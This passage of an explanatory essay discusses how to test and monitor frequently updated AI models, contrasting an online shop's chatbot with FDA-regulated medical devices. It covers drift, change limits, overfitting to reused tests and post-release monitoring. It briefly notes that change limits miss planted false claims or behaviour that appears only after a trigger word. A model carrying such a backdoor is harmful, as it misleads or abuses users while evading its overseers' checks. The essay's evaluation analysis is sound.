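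A customer who was wrongly told that a refund had gone through may not complain for a week, so waiting for such complaints before every release would increase the delay to more than eight days. The shop could instead release the update and use late complaints to decide whether to roll it back. Checking each language separately would also take longer, since testing five languages with the same precision would require five times as many tasks. Testing the smaller languages only once a week would reduce the work, but a fault that affected only customers who use them could then last for days.

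### Faults that nobody thought to test for

The main objection to such plans is that makers can test only for faults they have imagined. Meta's heart-trained model, which said goodbye at the wrong moments, could have passed all the shop's automated tests, because a misplaced goodbye doesn't stop a refund. The staff reading 60 answers might have noticed the problem, but only if the sample included enough of these goodbyes. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) observes that official guidance doesn't specify how makers should measure safety over time. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) adds that the FDA sets no threshold for how accurate a language model must be when it grades the tests.

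Supporters can rightly reply that a plan limits how far any one update can move a system, whatever the fault turns out to be, but small permitted changes can add up. Suppose each nightly update makes the shop's chatbot half a point worse at its tasks. If the developer compared each version only with the previous night's, nearly every update would pass, and after 30 nights the chatbot would have lost about 15 points. Comparing each version with the original would probably stop the decline at around 2 points. A developer who wants to limit drift therefore has to keep a fixed reference version and test every update against it.

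Even then, the limit applies only to what the tests measure. The shop could add a broader limit by holding back any update that changes the substance of more than, say, 2 percent of answers to a varied set of questions, or that brings the total changed since staff last reviewed the whole system above 10 percent. This could catch a new habit nobody predicted, such as constant goodbyes, if the shop counted an added goodbye as a change. It would miss a fault confined to a few conversations, such as a false claim planted about one product or abuse that appears only after a trigger word.

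Repeated testing can also make a test less reliable. If developers see the results of the same test every night and adjust the training until the model passes, it may improve on the test without getting better at the work. Under the December 2024 guidance, device makers who reuse test data should therefore explain how they will prevent this. The shop's supply of new tasks helps, provided the people who train the model don't write them.

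Monitoring after release can reveal faults that no test anticipated, so Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, favours moving much of the effort to that stage. It has proposed repeating a device's performance tests every night, partly to catch an outside supplier changing the underlying model without notice. But monitoring real use reveals a fault only after someone has encountered it. An online shop can refund a customer misled by its chatbot, but a hospital may not be able to undo the harm from a missed stroke. The hospital therefore has much more reason to accept slower updates in return for more testing before release.
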